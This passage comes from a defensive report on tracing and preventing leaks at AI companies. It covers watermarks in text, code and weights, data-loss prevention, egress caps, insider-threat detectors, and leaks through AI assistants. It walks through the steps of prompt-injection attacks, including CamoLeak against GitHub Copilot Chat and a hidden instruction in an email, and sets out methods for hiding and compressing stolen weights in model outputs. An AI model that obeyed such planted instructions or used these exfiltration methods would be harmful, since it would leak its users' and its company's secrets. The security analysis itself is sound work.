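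At 90% accuracy, the software would read all eleven choices in a recipient's number correctly only 31% of the time. But nearly every letter can carry a choice, so the company can repeat the number. Repeating it 15 times would take 165 letters, or two or three lines of text, and a majority vote on each choice would then recover the whole number more than 99.9% of the time if the errors are independent. They may well not be, since one crease or shadow can spoil a whole line. *TRACE* measures how many choices the software reads correctly, not how often it would name the wrong person.

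Marks are harder to preserve in photographs of a monitor, because a mark strong enough to survive one usually spoils the image, as Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *NiMark*. Their method leaves the image unchanged and creates a separate key that can later verify it, and they report better results than earlier methods. This suits an owner who wants to prove that a picture is hers. It is less useful for finding a leaker, because if every employee sees an identical image, a photograph of it can't show whose screen it came from.

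*Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) keeps the mark in the image and varies it from screen to screen. It is meant to resist an attack that earlier designs did not account for, in which a leaker photographs several screens and combines the pictures to weaken the mark. One person with access to several monitors can carry out this form of collusion alone.

Retyping a document removes all of these marks, because the typist copies the words but not the letter shapes, spacing or invisible characters. Marks in the wording survive retyping, but having a language model reword the document may remove most of the chosen words. A canary trap survives both, as long as the new version keeps the altered fact.

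### Source code: renaming, restructuring and rewriting

Code is hard to mark because a small error can stop it from running. Choi and colleagues at Singapore Management University hide the mark in choices that make no difference to the program. A variable's name can appear in any of four styles, such as `num_val` or `NumVal`, which encodes two bits. A comparison can be written as `a < b` or `b > a`, which encodes one. Their software spreads a 24-bit identifier over all such places in a file, takes a vote among several places for each bit if the file is long enough, and adds error correction. They wanted to record which AI model had generated a piece of code, but the 24 bits could instead hold an employee's number.

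The test used 1,750 files, most of them written by people and the rest by two language models. The attacker knows the method but has no access to the secret key or the detection software. Changes to layout or comments don't affect the mark, which uses neither. For other changes, recovery of the identifier depended heavily on file length. The table shows how often the software recovered the whole identifier, with the same error correction in both columns.

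| Change to the code | Files averaging 42 lines | Files averaging 463 lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Two variables renamed | 98.4% | 100% |
| Eight variables renamed | 1.6% | 99.6% |
| The most common markable pattern restructured throughout | 41.6% | 81.6% |
| A random 10% of the marked places altered | 9.8% | 94.1% |

The software found no identifier in any of the 1,750 files before marking, and none in marked files when it used the wrong key. In theory, the chance of a false match with one particular identifier is 1 in 16.8 million. A test on 1,750 files can show only that the rate is probably below 0.2%.

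Choi and colleagues had four capable language models, which were already old by 2026, restructure the marked code without changing what it did. The identifier survived in 0% to 1.6% of files.

They also proved that if the rewriter's output depends only on what the program does, it contains no information about any mark that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The marked and unmarked programs do the same thing, so the rewriter is equally likely to produce any given output from either one, and a correct match would be pure luck.

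Real language models don't quite meet that condition, because they read the code and keep parts of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to exploit this in *RoCoMark*. They trained their marking software against a language model that kept looking for better ways to rewrite the code, so the software learned to use features that tend to survive. They tested it against five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had the marked code and could run tests on it, but had never seen the original. A rewrite counted only if the code still worked.

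On average, 75.3% of the bits survived, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Against one of the five, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, all the bits survived in 46% of files, and the software wrongly matched 4.6% of unmarked files to a given mark. The best earlier method in the comparison recovered all the bits in 41% of files.

These marks have only four bits, enough for 16 recipients. If a company gave each of 16 employees a different mark and accused whoever matched a file rewritten in this way, it would accuse the right person 46% of the time and an innocent colleague 54% of the time. Longer marks are much harder to recover in full. If each bit has a 75.3% chance of surviving, all 24 bits of a longer identifier would survive about once in 900 times without error correction, which is consistent with the Singapore method's poor results.

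A large theft would give the company more marked files to combine. It could spread an eleven-bit employee number over about 70 files, so that each bit appears 25 times. Even if each bit were read with only 75% accuracy, a majority vote would recover the whole number about 96% of the time. That assumes the errors are independent and the company can still tell which file is which. But the errors may all lean the same way, because one model rewriting 70 files will have the same habits in each. Voting wouldn't correct for that.

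*SWaRL* (2026) reports that its marks survived better, but against weaker attackers. On one set of programming problems, its detector ranked a marked file above an unmarked one 82% of the time after one language model restructured the code, and 88% of the time after another did. The two models had only 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a leaker in late 2026 could use a far more capable model.

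All of these researchers assume that an owner marks finished code and then hands it out. But engineers at an AI company are constantly editing the same files. If each engineer's copy carried her own mark, she would upload the mark to the shared version along with her edits, and her colleagues would then download it. The company would have to remove marks on upload and add new ones on download, without confusing the tools that track changes. Marking a snapshot of the code for an outside contractor is much easier.

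### Model weights

Weights are the most promising thing to mark. They contain billions of numbers, which leaves plenty of room for a mark, and a thief can't have a language model rewrite them. He can still alter them by training the model further on new data (fine-tuning), storing the numbers less precisely to save memory (quantisation), or averaging them with another model's (merging). If he changes them too much, the model gets worse and loses its value.

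Many published marks show only who owns a model. *ZK-Trace* (2026) points out that proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving modification are separate abilities, and a scheme may have one without the others. An ownership mark is identical in every copy, so it can't single out a leaker, but tests of such marks still show how well hidden changes to the weights last:

- *FPEdit* (2025) found that its mark survived quantisation almost perfectly. Averaging the marked model with a clean one weakened the mark, and the larger the clean model's share, the less of it survived.
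- The mark in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) survived quantisation, every fine-tuning setup the researchers tried, and the removal of half the model's weights. Neither of the two older methods in the comparison survived fine-tuning.
- *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) fine-tuned its marked models on a general set of instructions and on a medical one, and most models kept their marks almost intact.

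*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark each copy of a model differently. The owner trains the model to give unusual but sensible answers to certain secret questions. If a suspicious service appears online, the owner asks it those questions and counts the expected answers, without seeing the weights.

In one test, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give planted answers to up to 24,576 questions, without much loss of quality. After fine-tuning on a public set of instructions, the model still gave 77% of the planted answers when there were 1,024 questions, and more than 60% when there were 8,192. An older design, which paired ordinary English questions with random answers, kept only 9% of the answers when there were 1,024 questions.

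They also put a limit on false alarms. If the owner picks each secret answer at random from k candidates, asks M questions and claims a match when more than m answers are right, the probability of wrongly claiming someone else's model is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

The experiments used k = 3. With 100 questions and a threshold of 60, the limit on the owner's risk of claiming an unrelated model as her own is below one in a million. She can therefore lose 39 of the 100 answers to fine-tuning and still have a strong case. This limit does not cover the risk of naming the wrong recipient.

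To identify recipients, Nasery and colleagues give each copy a random selection of the questions. When a suspicious model gives a secret answer, every copy with that question gets a point, and the copy with the most points is the likely source. They simulated 2,048 copies and three colluders who ran their copies side by side. When the copies disagreed, the colluders gave the majority answer, gave the minority answer, or refused to reply. With more than about 2,000 questions, or roughly 500 in each copy, the owner almost always identified at least one colluder.

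The number of questions their proof requires rises steeply with the number of colluders, and is about 20 times higher for three than for two. They don't expect this to matter much, because running several copies multiplies the colluders' costs. But colluders who average their copies into one model pay to run only that model. The experiments also didn't combine collusion with fine-tuning, though a thief could easily do both.

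Averaging copies can defeat the marks. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested this on models that generate images. When several recipients averaged their copies, earlier marking methods typically read fewer than 70% of the bits correctly. At 70%, an eleven-bit number would be read correctly only 2% of the time. The colluders needed no special skill or knowledge of the marks.

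Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, designed their marks with averaging in mind. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks called experts and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The owner makes small changes to the weights so that a secret phrase makes the model send text to particular experts. Each copy has a 16-digit number, with digits from 0 to 3, and each digit corresponds to one such change. The owner trains the 64 possible changes once and can then mark a new copy by adding 16 of them, with no further training.

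Liu and colleagues made 50 marked copies of each of five models and read every digit of every copy's code correctly. They report tracing copies at least 98.8% of the time when they could only send questions to the model, and up to 100% when they had its weights. To avoid accusing someone over an unmarked model, they also check whether the suspect model behaves more like the marked version than the original. They assume an attacker who can alter the weights in any way but lacks the resources to train an equivalent model. They report that the marks survive a range of removal attempts, and that they survive colluders averaging their copies if the number of colluders stays within a limit that depends on the length of the code and the number of customers.

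Sixteen digits are far fewer than the thousands of choices in Tardos's proof. They may be enough partly because averaging two copies leaves both marks in place at about half strength, so the owner can look for both, whereas colluders who edit a document keep only one version at each place.

The scheme fails if anyone gets the unmarked original. Liu and colleagues assume that only the owner has it, which is reasonable for a company that sends its weights to customers. They mention the French developer Mistral, which blamed an employee of one such customer for leaking a model that reportedly carried a watermark. Inside an AI company, however, the people who train the model work on the original. Others may all use a single copy on a server, in which case the server's logs are more useful than a mark.

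### What a match proves

A match is good evidence that the leaked copy came from the one the company gave to a particular person, but it doesn't show that this person leaked it. Someone else may have broken into her account, photographed her screen or picked up her printout. Whoever holds the key and the list of marks could also make a copy with her mark on it, so a company that wants to dismiss or sue someone should be able to show who had access to the key and the list. The company should also keep the detection software private. Choi and colleagues warn that a leaker who could keep testing copies would eventually find one that escapes detection.

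A match is also weaker evidence when the company checks more people. If a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly matching each innocent person, checking 2,000 innocent recipients would produce two false matches on average. Tardos's ε avoids this problem because it limits the chance of accusing even one innocent person. Most of the recent tests report false matches for one mark at a time, if at all.

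If someone explains an idea in her own words, her explanation won't contain the mark. The theorem about rewritten code shows why. If a mark doesn't affect what a program does, someone who describes what the program does will leave the mark out, whether or not she means to.

The theorem does not apply to a canary trap, because a canary trap changes the content itself. If an engineer tells a rival that the filter discards 31% of documents, the number narrows the search to the half of recipients whose copies gave that figure. But if she says only that the company filters documents by comparing two small models' predictions, she reveals the method without repeating any altered detail. The company could trace that leak only if it had given some of its engineers a false description of the method.

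## Tests of monitoring for data flows and staff behaviour

Unlike a mark, monitoring can catch a leak while the copy is still leaving the company or the person taking it still works there. Most published tests cover egress limits and behaviour analytics. The case for data loss prevention and taint tracking rests more on how they work and on expert opinion than on tests.

### Inspecting outgoing content

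DLP software runs on laptops, mail servers and network gateways. Its simplest rules match patterns. For example, a company might block any email to an outside address that contains the words "Highly restricted", a project's codeword, or a string that looks like a server password. These rules are an easy way to catch careless people, but an engineer who wants to get around them can delete the "Highly restricted" heading or put the file in a password-protected archive that the software can't open.

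DLP can also compare outgoing files with a list of known secrets. The security team runs each secret document through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. An outgoing file that produces the same string is almost certainly the same file. But changing a single comma produces a different string, so a more tolerant version hashes short overlapping passages. For example, a 2,000-word training recipe contains 1,993 overlapping runs of eight words. An email that quotes 50 consecutive words from it will match 43 of them, even if the rest of the email is new. If the sender changes every eighth word, no run will match, and a language model could reword the whole text in seconds.

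A trained classifier works better on reworded text. The security team collects examples of secret and ordinary documents and trains a model to estimate which kind a new message resembles. This is hard at an AI company, where a secret note about filtering training data uses the same vocabulary as a published paper on the same subject. Even if the classifier wrongly blocks only one message in a thousand, it will block 300 harmless messages a day at a company where 3,000 staff each send 100. The security team would probably then set it to report messages instead of blocking them.

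Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put data loss prevention (DLP) at the third of their five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. They combine it with limits on screenshots, printing and the clipboard, and with bans on USB drives and personal devices, because data could otherwise leave by these routes without being inspected. They give no figures for how often DLP catches a leak, so their recommendation is a judgement about how it should work.

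### Following copies through the operating system

Taint tracking ignores what a file contains and records where its contents came from. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can do this because programs have to go through it to open a file or send data. Suppose an engineer wants to smuggle out a recipe that carries the tag "training data":

1. She opens the recipe in a text editor. The kernel notes that the editor has read tagged data.
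2. She saves part of it under a harmless name. The kernel tags the new file, because the editor that wrote it had read tagged data.
3. She compresses and encrypts the new file. The compression program has now read tagged data too, so the archive gets the tag.
4. She tries to upload the archive through her browser. The browser has to read the archive first, and the kernel then blocks it from sending anything to an unapproved address.

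Encryption would have defeated a DLP filter, but it makes no difference here because the kernel never looks at the content.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce the technique in two stages. At their third level, files carry tags that restrict where programs can write them, for example by blocking syncing to an outside cloud service. At the fourth level, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed hackers, the kernel also tags every copy, export and intermediate file. Sending tagged data to an unauthorised destination then requires an explicit exemption, which the system logs.

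The drawback is that labels spread, a problem Denning also ran into in her early work on information flow. Once the editor has read the recipe, the kernel tags whatever the editor saves next, because it can't distinguish a paragraph of the recipe from a shopping list. A mail program that has opened one tagged attachment may be unable to email anyone outside the company until the user restarts it. Following each value inside a program would be more precise but would slow the program down. The tags also work only on computers that enforce them, so an engineer can read the recipe on a protected laptop and type it into her phone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer no test results for this approach or for DLP.

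### Capping outgoing traffic

An egress limit is cruder than either of these because it only counts how much data leaves, so encrypting the data doesn't help a thief get around it. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* draws the same distinction for links between AI chips, where a limit deals only with the amount and rate of communication, whereas a network tap typically collects the content.

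Under the cap of one megabit per second in the earlier example, sending out a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) would take about 93 days, but sending a 10-kilobyte note describing a training method would take 0.08 seconds. To delay the note by even one day, the company would have to lower the cap to less than one bit per second, which is too slow for email.

The technology for capping traffic already exists. *SNAS* (2026) describes how the data company Snowflake limits the bandwidth of programs that its customers run in isolated environments. For each packet, a small program in the kernel looks up the permitted rate, calculates the earliest time the packet may leave, and stamps it with that time. At one megabit a second, a 1,500-byte packet would have to wait 12 milliseconds after the previous one. Snowflake did this to stop customers' programs from using too much of the network, but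 the same mechanism would also slow down someone stealing data.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that weights might be much easier to secure than emails or source code because they are so large. Limiting uploads makes sense only if a company's normal outgoing traffic is of roughly the same scale as its weights. But a company selling access to a model has to send its answers to customers, and if this traffic is thousands of times larger than the weights, a thief can hide the weights in it. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader calculated how long a theft would take if each customer session leaked 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte model. It would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month and about five months at a billion.

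*Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size. A cap on outgoing data just high enough to serve customers would then delay a thief by about one day. These figures are rough guesses. One commenter put both at between one and ten terabytes, counting traffic per data centre, which could mean a delay of a few hours to ten days. Another pointed out that if a thief used the whole allowance, every customer's request would fail and someone would notice. To avoid notice, a thief would have to use only the spare capacity kept for busy periods. If that were a fifth of normal traffic, the theft would take five days instead of one.

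Some valuable parts of a model are smaller. The same post considers a team that runs a public model with a private add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes of extra weights. If the team normally sends out 0.7 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the full allowance could take the add-on in about 20 minutes to seven hours, depending on its size.

### Compression helps both sides

A company could lower its cap by compressing its answers before they leave the server. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this. Ordinary compression reduces text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it predicts which words are likely to come next, and likely words need fewer bits. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to about 18% with a general model, and to 9% with add-ons trained on particular subjects. For maths and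 coding problems, asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it reduced the text to about 3%. If all of a company's traffic compressed this well, a one-day delay would become about 11 days at 9% and about a month at 3%.

Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the secure server attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A larger model inside answers them, and the small one revises its solution. The questions don't have to cross the network, because the server can run a copy of the small model to reproduce them. Among problems that the small model got wrong and the large one could solve, this corrected 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

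These figures overstate how well the method works. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems, and the small model corrected 67% of the same set when it answered its own questions. The results were similarly close on most of the other tests, so most of the gain came from letting the small model think for longer. If later versions can convey real help in ten bits, that will help protect weights but make methods harder to protect, because a rival's engineers who already know the field might likewise need only a few yes-or-no answers to reconstruct a secret.

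Thieves can compress too. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the thief has broken into a server that answers customers' requests and hides the weights in answers sent to accounts he controls. The number of days he needs is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of that data in which he can hide something. If the company has a probability p of detecting him on any given day, he succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

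Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has 10,000 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what they receive. If each account gets ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes, stealing one terabyte of weights takes 91 years. If images and half an hour of speech bring each account's daily total to 15 megabytes, it takes 67 days. With a 2% chance of detection each day, the attacker has a 26% chance of finishing those 67 days undetected. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size first cuts the time to about four days and raises that chance to 92%.

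Companies normally compress a model only two- to fourfold, because they need to run it efficiently afterwards. A thief can compress it much further and repair the damage with additional training. Brown and colleagues compressed a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, roughly sixteenfold, to just over one bit per parameter. They then trained it on a billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 0.01% of the amount used to create it. It lost only 1.6% on a standard knowledge test.

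They also suggest that compression of 100 times or more may be possible for larger models. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model resembled the originals, not from tests of the restored model. The sixteenfold result comes from a model hundreds of times smaller than the ones worth stealing, but if it holds for large models, it would cancel the whole benefit of the defender's 9% text compression.

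### Checking the answers for hidden data

A company can also look for weights hidden in its model's answers, but simple filters don't help much. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) notes that a filter for long strings of numbers fails if the thief turns the numbers into words. A filter that flags improbable text works better, but a skilled thief can hide data in natural-looking sentences.

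Their own method relies on a language model's random choices being repeatable. The model picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The company logs every question, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server then reruns a random sample of the logged questions with the same model and seeds. If the original server has not been tampered with, the rerun should produce almost exactly the same tokens. Small differences occur because rounding depends on the order in which computers add numbers. The system flags any token that differs by more than rounding could plausibly explain. To avoid being flagged, a thief can hide data only in the few tokens where two legitimate runs might differ.

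On a 30-billion-parameter model, this limited a thief to using less than 0.5% of the outgoing data. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. Rinberg and colleagues report the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another. The higher rate would give investigators 100 times as many false alarms to check.

The 200-day figure also assumes that the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could compress them sixteenfold, the 200 days would shrink to less than two weeks. That would still give a security team much longer to react than a day. The method needs a verification server that the thief hasn't broken into, logs he can't alter, and a sample he can't predict. It also assumes that he has no other way to send data, such as varying the timing of the answers.

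RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design that uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Such a centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. None of this research covers an insider with physical access who copies the weights to a disk, a case that Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude.

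### Looking for unusual behaviour

The simplest behaviour analytics compares the number of files an employee opens each day with her own average. If an engineer usually opens about 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, opening 90 in one day is five standard deviations above her average and triggers an alert. More elaborate systems also compare her with colleagues in the same job and track when she logs in, which websites she visits and whether she connects a USB drive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also monitor automated accounts and critical systems, and look for signs such as a new route into a compartment or repeated copying from several compartments to one place.

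This monitoring can detect an engineer who downloads the whole codebase the week before she leaves. It is much less likely to detect one who copies three extra files a day, and it won't detect one who memorises a document she opens every morning.

Companies rarely publish records of their own insiders, so researchers mostly test detectors on the CERT datasets, simulated activity logs created at Carnegie Mellon University. The logs cover logins, emails, files, websites and external devices at an imaginary company in 2010 and 2011. Domain experts planted the misuse by hand. *Insight-LLM* (2025), which presents one of the detectors tested on them, gives the sizes of two versions:

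| Version | Employees | Planted insiders | Recorded activities | Malicious activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 32.8 million | 7,316 |
| r5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 79.9 million | 10,306 |

In r4.2, about one activity in 4,500 is malicious, which seems realistically rare. But 7% of the staff are malicious insiders, probably far more than at any real company. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) calls r4.2 a "dense" dataset for this reason and gives a slightly different count of 7,323 malicious activities.

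Scores on these datasets are hard to compare because researchers use different units. "Insight-LLM" scores each activity separately, for example, while other detectors score a whole day of one person's work.

### Detectors built on language models

Since 2025, many new detectors have used language models. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) cites some that divide the work among several models and others that fine-tune one model on logs. In a common design, software writes out each employee's day as text, and engineers fine-tune a model on the days of people with no recorded misuse. The model then predicts the text of a new day. The worse its predictions, the higher the day's anomaly score.

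*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) tested a detector of this kind, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, on r4.2. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen day of misuse gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary day, so guessing would give 0.5. The detector got 0.663 when it scored the whole record, in which the model had to predict the date, the employee's position in the organisation and a simulated personality profile as well as the employee's actions. It got 0.843 when it scored only the actions.

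Even a result of 0.843 means that about 16% of ordinary days score higher than the average day of misuse. In a company of 1,000 people, roughly 160 innocent colleagues would rank above the insider on a typical day of misuse. Some of the 70 insiders may stand out much more clearly, but a security team wouldn't know in advance whether it was dealing with one of those insiders.

The scores also partly reflect who people are. When Angdembay replaced the profile in a day's record with another employee's and left the actions unchanged, the fine-tuned model predicted the same actions less well. An employee with an unusual job or personality could therefore get a high score for doing exactly what a colleague does. The standard measure largely fails to show this, because 99.5% of its comparisons are between days of different people. An investigator usually wants to know which of one person's days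 was abnormal. When the comparison was between days of the same person, scoring only the actions raised the result from 0.684 to 0.851, with improvement for 58 of the 70 insiders.

Data from real organisations are scarce. *RedChronos* (2025) describes a language-model system that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu uses in its security centre. On past logs, the system reduced the number of samples that staff would have to analyse by about 90%. This figure doesn't measure how many real threats were in the discarded samples, and discarding 90% of samples at random would give the same reduction.

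### What simulated logs leave out

*OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a newer synthetic benchmark, lists several weaknesses of the CERT data. Nothing guarantees that the logs agree with one another, so an email may not match a file record. None of the insiders tricks a colleague into handing over access or gathers data in several stages before taking it out. The logs contain no Slack conversations, pull requests or project tickets, which hold much of an AI company's knowledge. They also contain no activity by AI agents acting through employees' accounts. Angdembay also had to correct the data's labels, released as a calendar of misuse, before using them.

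A newer simulation can fix many of these faults, but it can't establish a real company's false-alarm rate. That rate depends on the unusual things innocent employees do, such as moving terabytes of data before a deadline or logging in at 3 a.m. to rescue a failed training run, and a simulation includes only the behaviour its designers thought of.

The simulated thieves have the same limitation. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) had language models generate system logs, 1% of which showed insider activity, and tested whether language models could find those logs. A good result might only mean that language models can recognise the kind of theft that language models invent. No simulation can show how a real thief would behave if she knew about the monitoring and had months to avoid it.

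### Thirty false alarms for one leaker

Suppose a detector works far better than the one Angdembay tested. Each month it flags 90% of leakers and only 1% of innocent people. The company has 3,000 staff, one of whom is leaking. On average, the detector will flag 0.9 leakers and 2,999 × 0.01 ≈ 30 innocent people. The chance that any one alert is right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 30) ≈ 3%.

This is the base-rate problem. Innocent people outnumber the leaker so heavily that even a detector with a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. Over a year, the company will get about 360 false alerts, and if she is active in only one month, the chance that any given alert is right will fall to about 1 in 400.

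The same arithmetic shows that a test dataset can be very misleading. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, 87% of its alerts would be correct on r4.2, where 70 of 1,000 people are insiders, and 48% would be correct on logs where 1% of entries are malicious.

One way to reduce false alerts is to combine signals and investigate only people who trigger more than one. For their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest comparing building-entry records, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of communications. Suppose the company adds a second detector with the same error rates and acts only when both raise an alert. If their errors are independent, false alerts fall from 30 a month to about one every three months. But errors often have a common cause. An engineer rushing to meet a deadline may work at night, download more files and enter the building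 at odd hours. If a fifth of the people wrongly flagged by the first detector also trigger the second, there will still be six false alerts a month.

Another reply is to concentrate on departing staff, who have an opportunity to take files and sometimes a new employer who would want them. Suppose 30 people leave each month and there is an even chance that the leaker is one of them. Monitoring only those 30 would produce a false alert about once every three months, and 60% of alerts would be correct. The company would miss every leaker who stays and anyone who copies files before giving notice. It could catch some of the second group by checking departing employees' earlier activity, if it has kept the logs.

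The third reply is that an alert should only start an inquiry. Thirty alerts a month is manageable if each takes a few hours to check. If reviewers clear 95% of the innocent people and recognise the leaker 80% of the time, 1.5 false accusations a month will remain, and about a third of the accusations will be right.

| Approach (invented figures) | Chance of catching the leaker in a month | False alerts a month | Chance that an alert is right |
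|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 30 | 3% |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 81% | 0.3 | 73% |
| Two detectors with overlapping errors | 81% | 6 | 12% |
| One detector, departing staff only | 45% | 0.3 | 60% |
| One detector, then human review | 72% | 1.5 | 32% |

All four alternatives make alerts more reliable but miss more leakers. A company can combine them, for instance by setting a more sensitive threshold for departing staff and requiring two signals for everyone else. It would separately have to decide whether a 32% chance of being right justifies searching someone's laptop, and consider how such searches affect other staff.

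Human review also depends on what reviewers see. Some systems explain an alert by naming patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse, and a reviewer may take this to mean that the model has recognised "insider behaviour". Angdembay tested this by removing five such patterns from the detector. Its predictions of employees' actions got worse, but no more so on days of misuse than on similar ordinary days. The test compared the removal with a control, a similar change to the model that left the patterns in place, and the result depended on how one measured "similar". In 33 of 34 runs across seven models, Angdembay estimates that a modest change in that measure would make the apparent effect disappear. A reviewer would do better to start with the log and check which files the person opened, where those files went and whether the person's work required it.

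## AI assistants with access to internal code

Monitoring tools record which files a person opens. Those records are less useful when she works through an AI assistant, because the assistant opens the files and tells her what they contain. It may also tell her about files she isn't allowed to open. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule if the assistant searches with broader permissions than hers, or if its developers trained it on documents she isn't allowed to see.

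### Answers drawn from restricted files

Most assistants search the company's documents and code before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The company first builds an index, using software that splits every document and code file into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When an engineer asks a question, the software converts the question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the text the model receives.

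To build the index, the software needs an account that can read everything. If searches also run under that account, they return the best matches even when the person asking isn't allowed to read them. For example, the evaluation engineer who couldn't open the data-filtering recipe might ask why a new model is bad at legal questions. The best match may be the paragraph of the recipe that explains why the filter removes most court documents. The assistant will summarise it for her, and the file system's log will show only that the indexing account read the recipe weeks earlier.

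In Denning's terms, an index of every compartment has the combined classification of all of them, so only people cleared for every compartment should be able to search it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies see this kind of leak as a growing concern, but the evidence they give is thin. One of their two examples is a 2021 experiment in which researchers planted files in the training data of code-completion software to make it suggest weak encryption. The other is CamoLeak, an attack on an assistant that had only its user's permissions.

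Office software provides a more direct example. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, cites a 2024 report that customers had found Microsoft's Copilot could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails.

### CamoLeak and the limits of inherited permissions

The obvious remedy is to give the assistant the same permissions as the person using it. The software then withholds from the model any passage that person couldn't open. This is only as reliable as the access lists. A folder shared with the whole company by mistake may go unnoticed for years if nobody knows where to look, but an assistant can find it in seconds.

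Even with correct lists, an outsider may be able to misuse the assistant. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz discovered how to do this with GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant built into the code-hosting site GitHub. He explains the attack in Legit Security's *CamoLeak*:

1. The attacker proposes a change to some code and adds a comment that GitHub hides from readers. The comment contains instructions for Copilot.
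2. The victim asks Copilot to explain the proposed change. Copilot receives the hidden comment along with everything else on the page.
3. The instructions tell Copilot to search the victim's private code, for example for "AWS_KEY", a label for credentials to Amazon's cloud service. Copilot can do this because it has the victim's permissions.
4. Copilot spells out what it found as a row of invisible images, one for each character. The victim's browser fetches them, and the attacker's server learns the text from the order of the requests.

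GitHub had tried to prevent the last step. Browsers on its site load images only from GitHub's own addresses, and its image server, Camo, fetches outside images only if GitHub has signed their addresses in advance. An attacker therefore couldn't put the stolen text in a new image address. Mayraz got around this by having GitHub sign one address for each letter and symbol beforehand, so that he could spell out the stolen text with a sequence of images.

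He used it to extract the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. The Copilot Chat vulnerability was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, and GitHub had fixed it by 14 August by turning off images in the product altogether. This was a demonstration, not a real theft, but the weakness is common. In 2024, Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* described an earlier leak through images in the same product and listed similar ones in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and others. GitHub fixed that earlier leak by blocking images from untrusted domains, but CamoLeak sent its requests through a trusted domain.

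At one image per character, a page of pseudocode would need only about 2,000 images. The attacker could also be a company engineer outside a compartment, who could hide a comment in shared code and wait for someone inside the compartment to ask an assistant about that code.

Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack that works without images. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the email to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, and it finds the figure, $7 million, in her mailbox and suggests 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it. Bhatt and colleagues show that the attack is possible but give no success rate. A date conveys very little information, but it is enough for some secrets, such as the share of documents that a filter should discard.

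Filters that look for hidden instructions miss some of them, and a filter on outgoing text would not normally stop a meeting date. Bhatt and colleagues propose checking the permissions of everyone who will receive the output, as well as the requester's. If Alice is writing to Bob, the assistant may use only documents they can both read, unless Alice explicitly agrees to more. In a chat channel with 200 members, it could use only what all 200 may read. This rule would prevent the revenue leak, but it would also block many useful answers. It wouldn't have stopped CamoLeak, where Copilot was answering only the victim and the data left through her browser.

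### Asking the model to keep the secret

A company could instead give the model all the passages, tell it who is asking, and rely on it to withhold anything that person isn't allowed to see. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested whether models can follow such rules when they answer questions from a database. It compared putting the rules in the prompt, checking permission in a separate step before answering, and fine-tuning the model on examples. Models still answered some people who lacked permission and refused some who had it.

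*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is based on the observation that, for the same question, a model's internal activity falls into separate regions depending on the user's permission class. The method pushes that activity towards the right region as the model answers, without retraining. This might reduce mistakes, but the model still has access to the restricted information. Filtering out restricted passages before they reach the model is safer because the model then can't repeat them.

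### What a model learns in training

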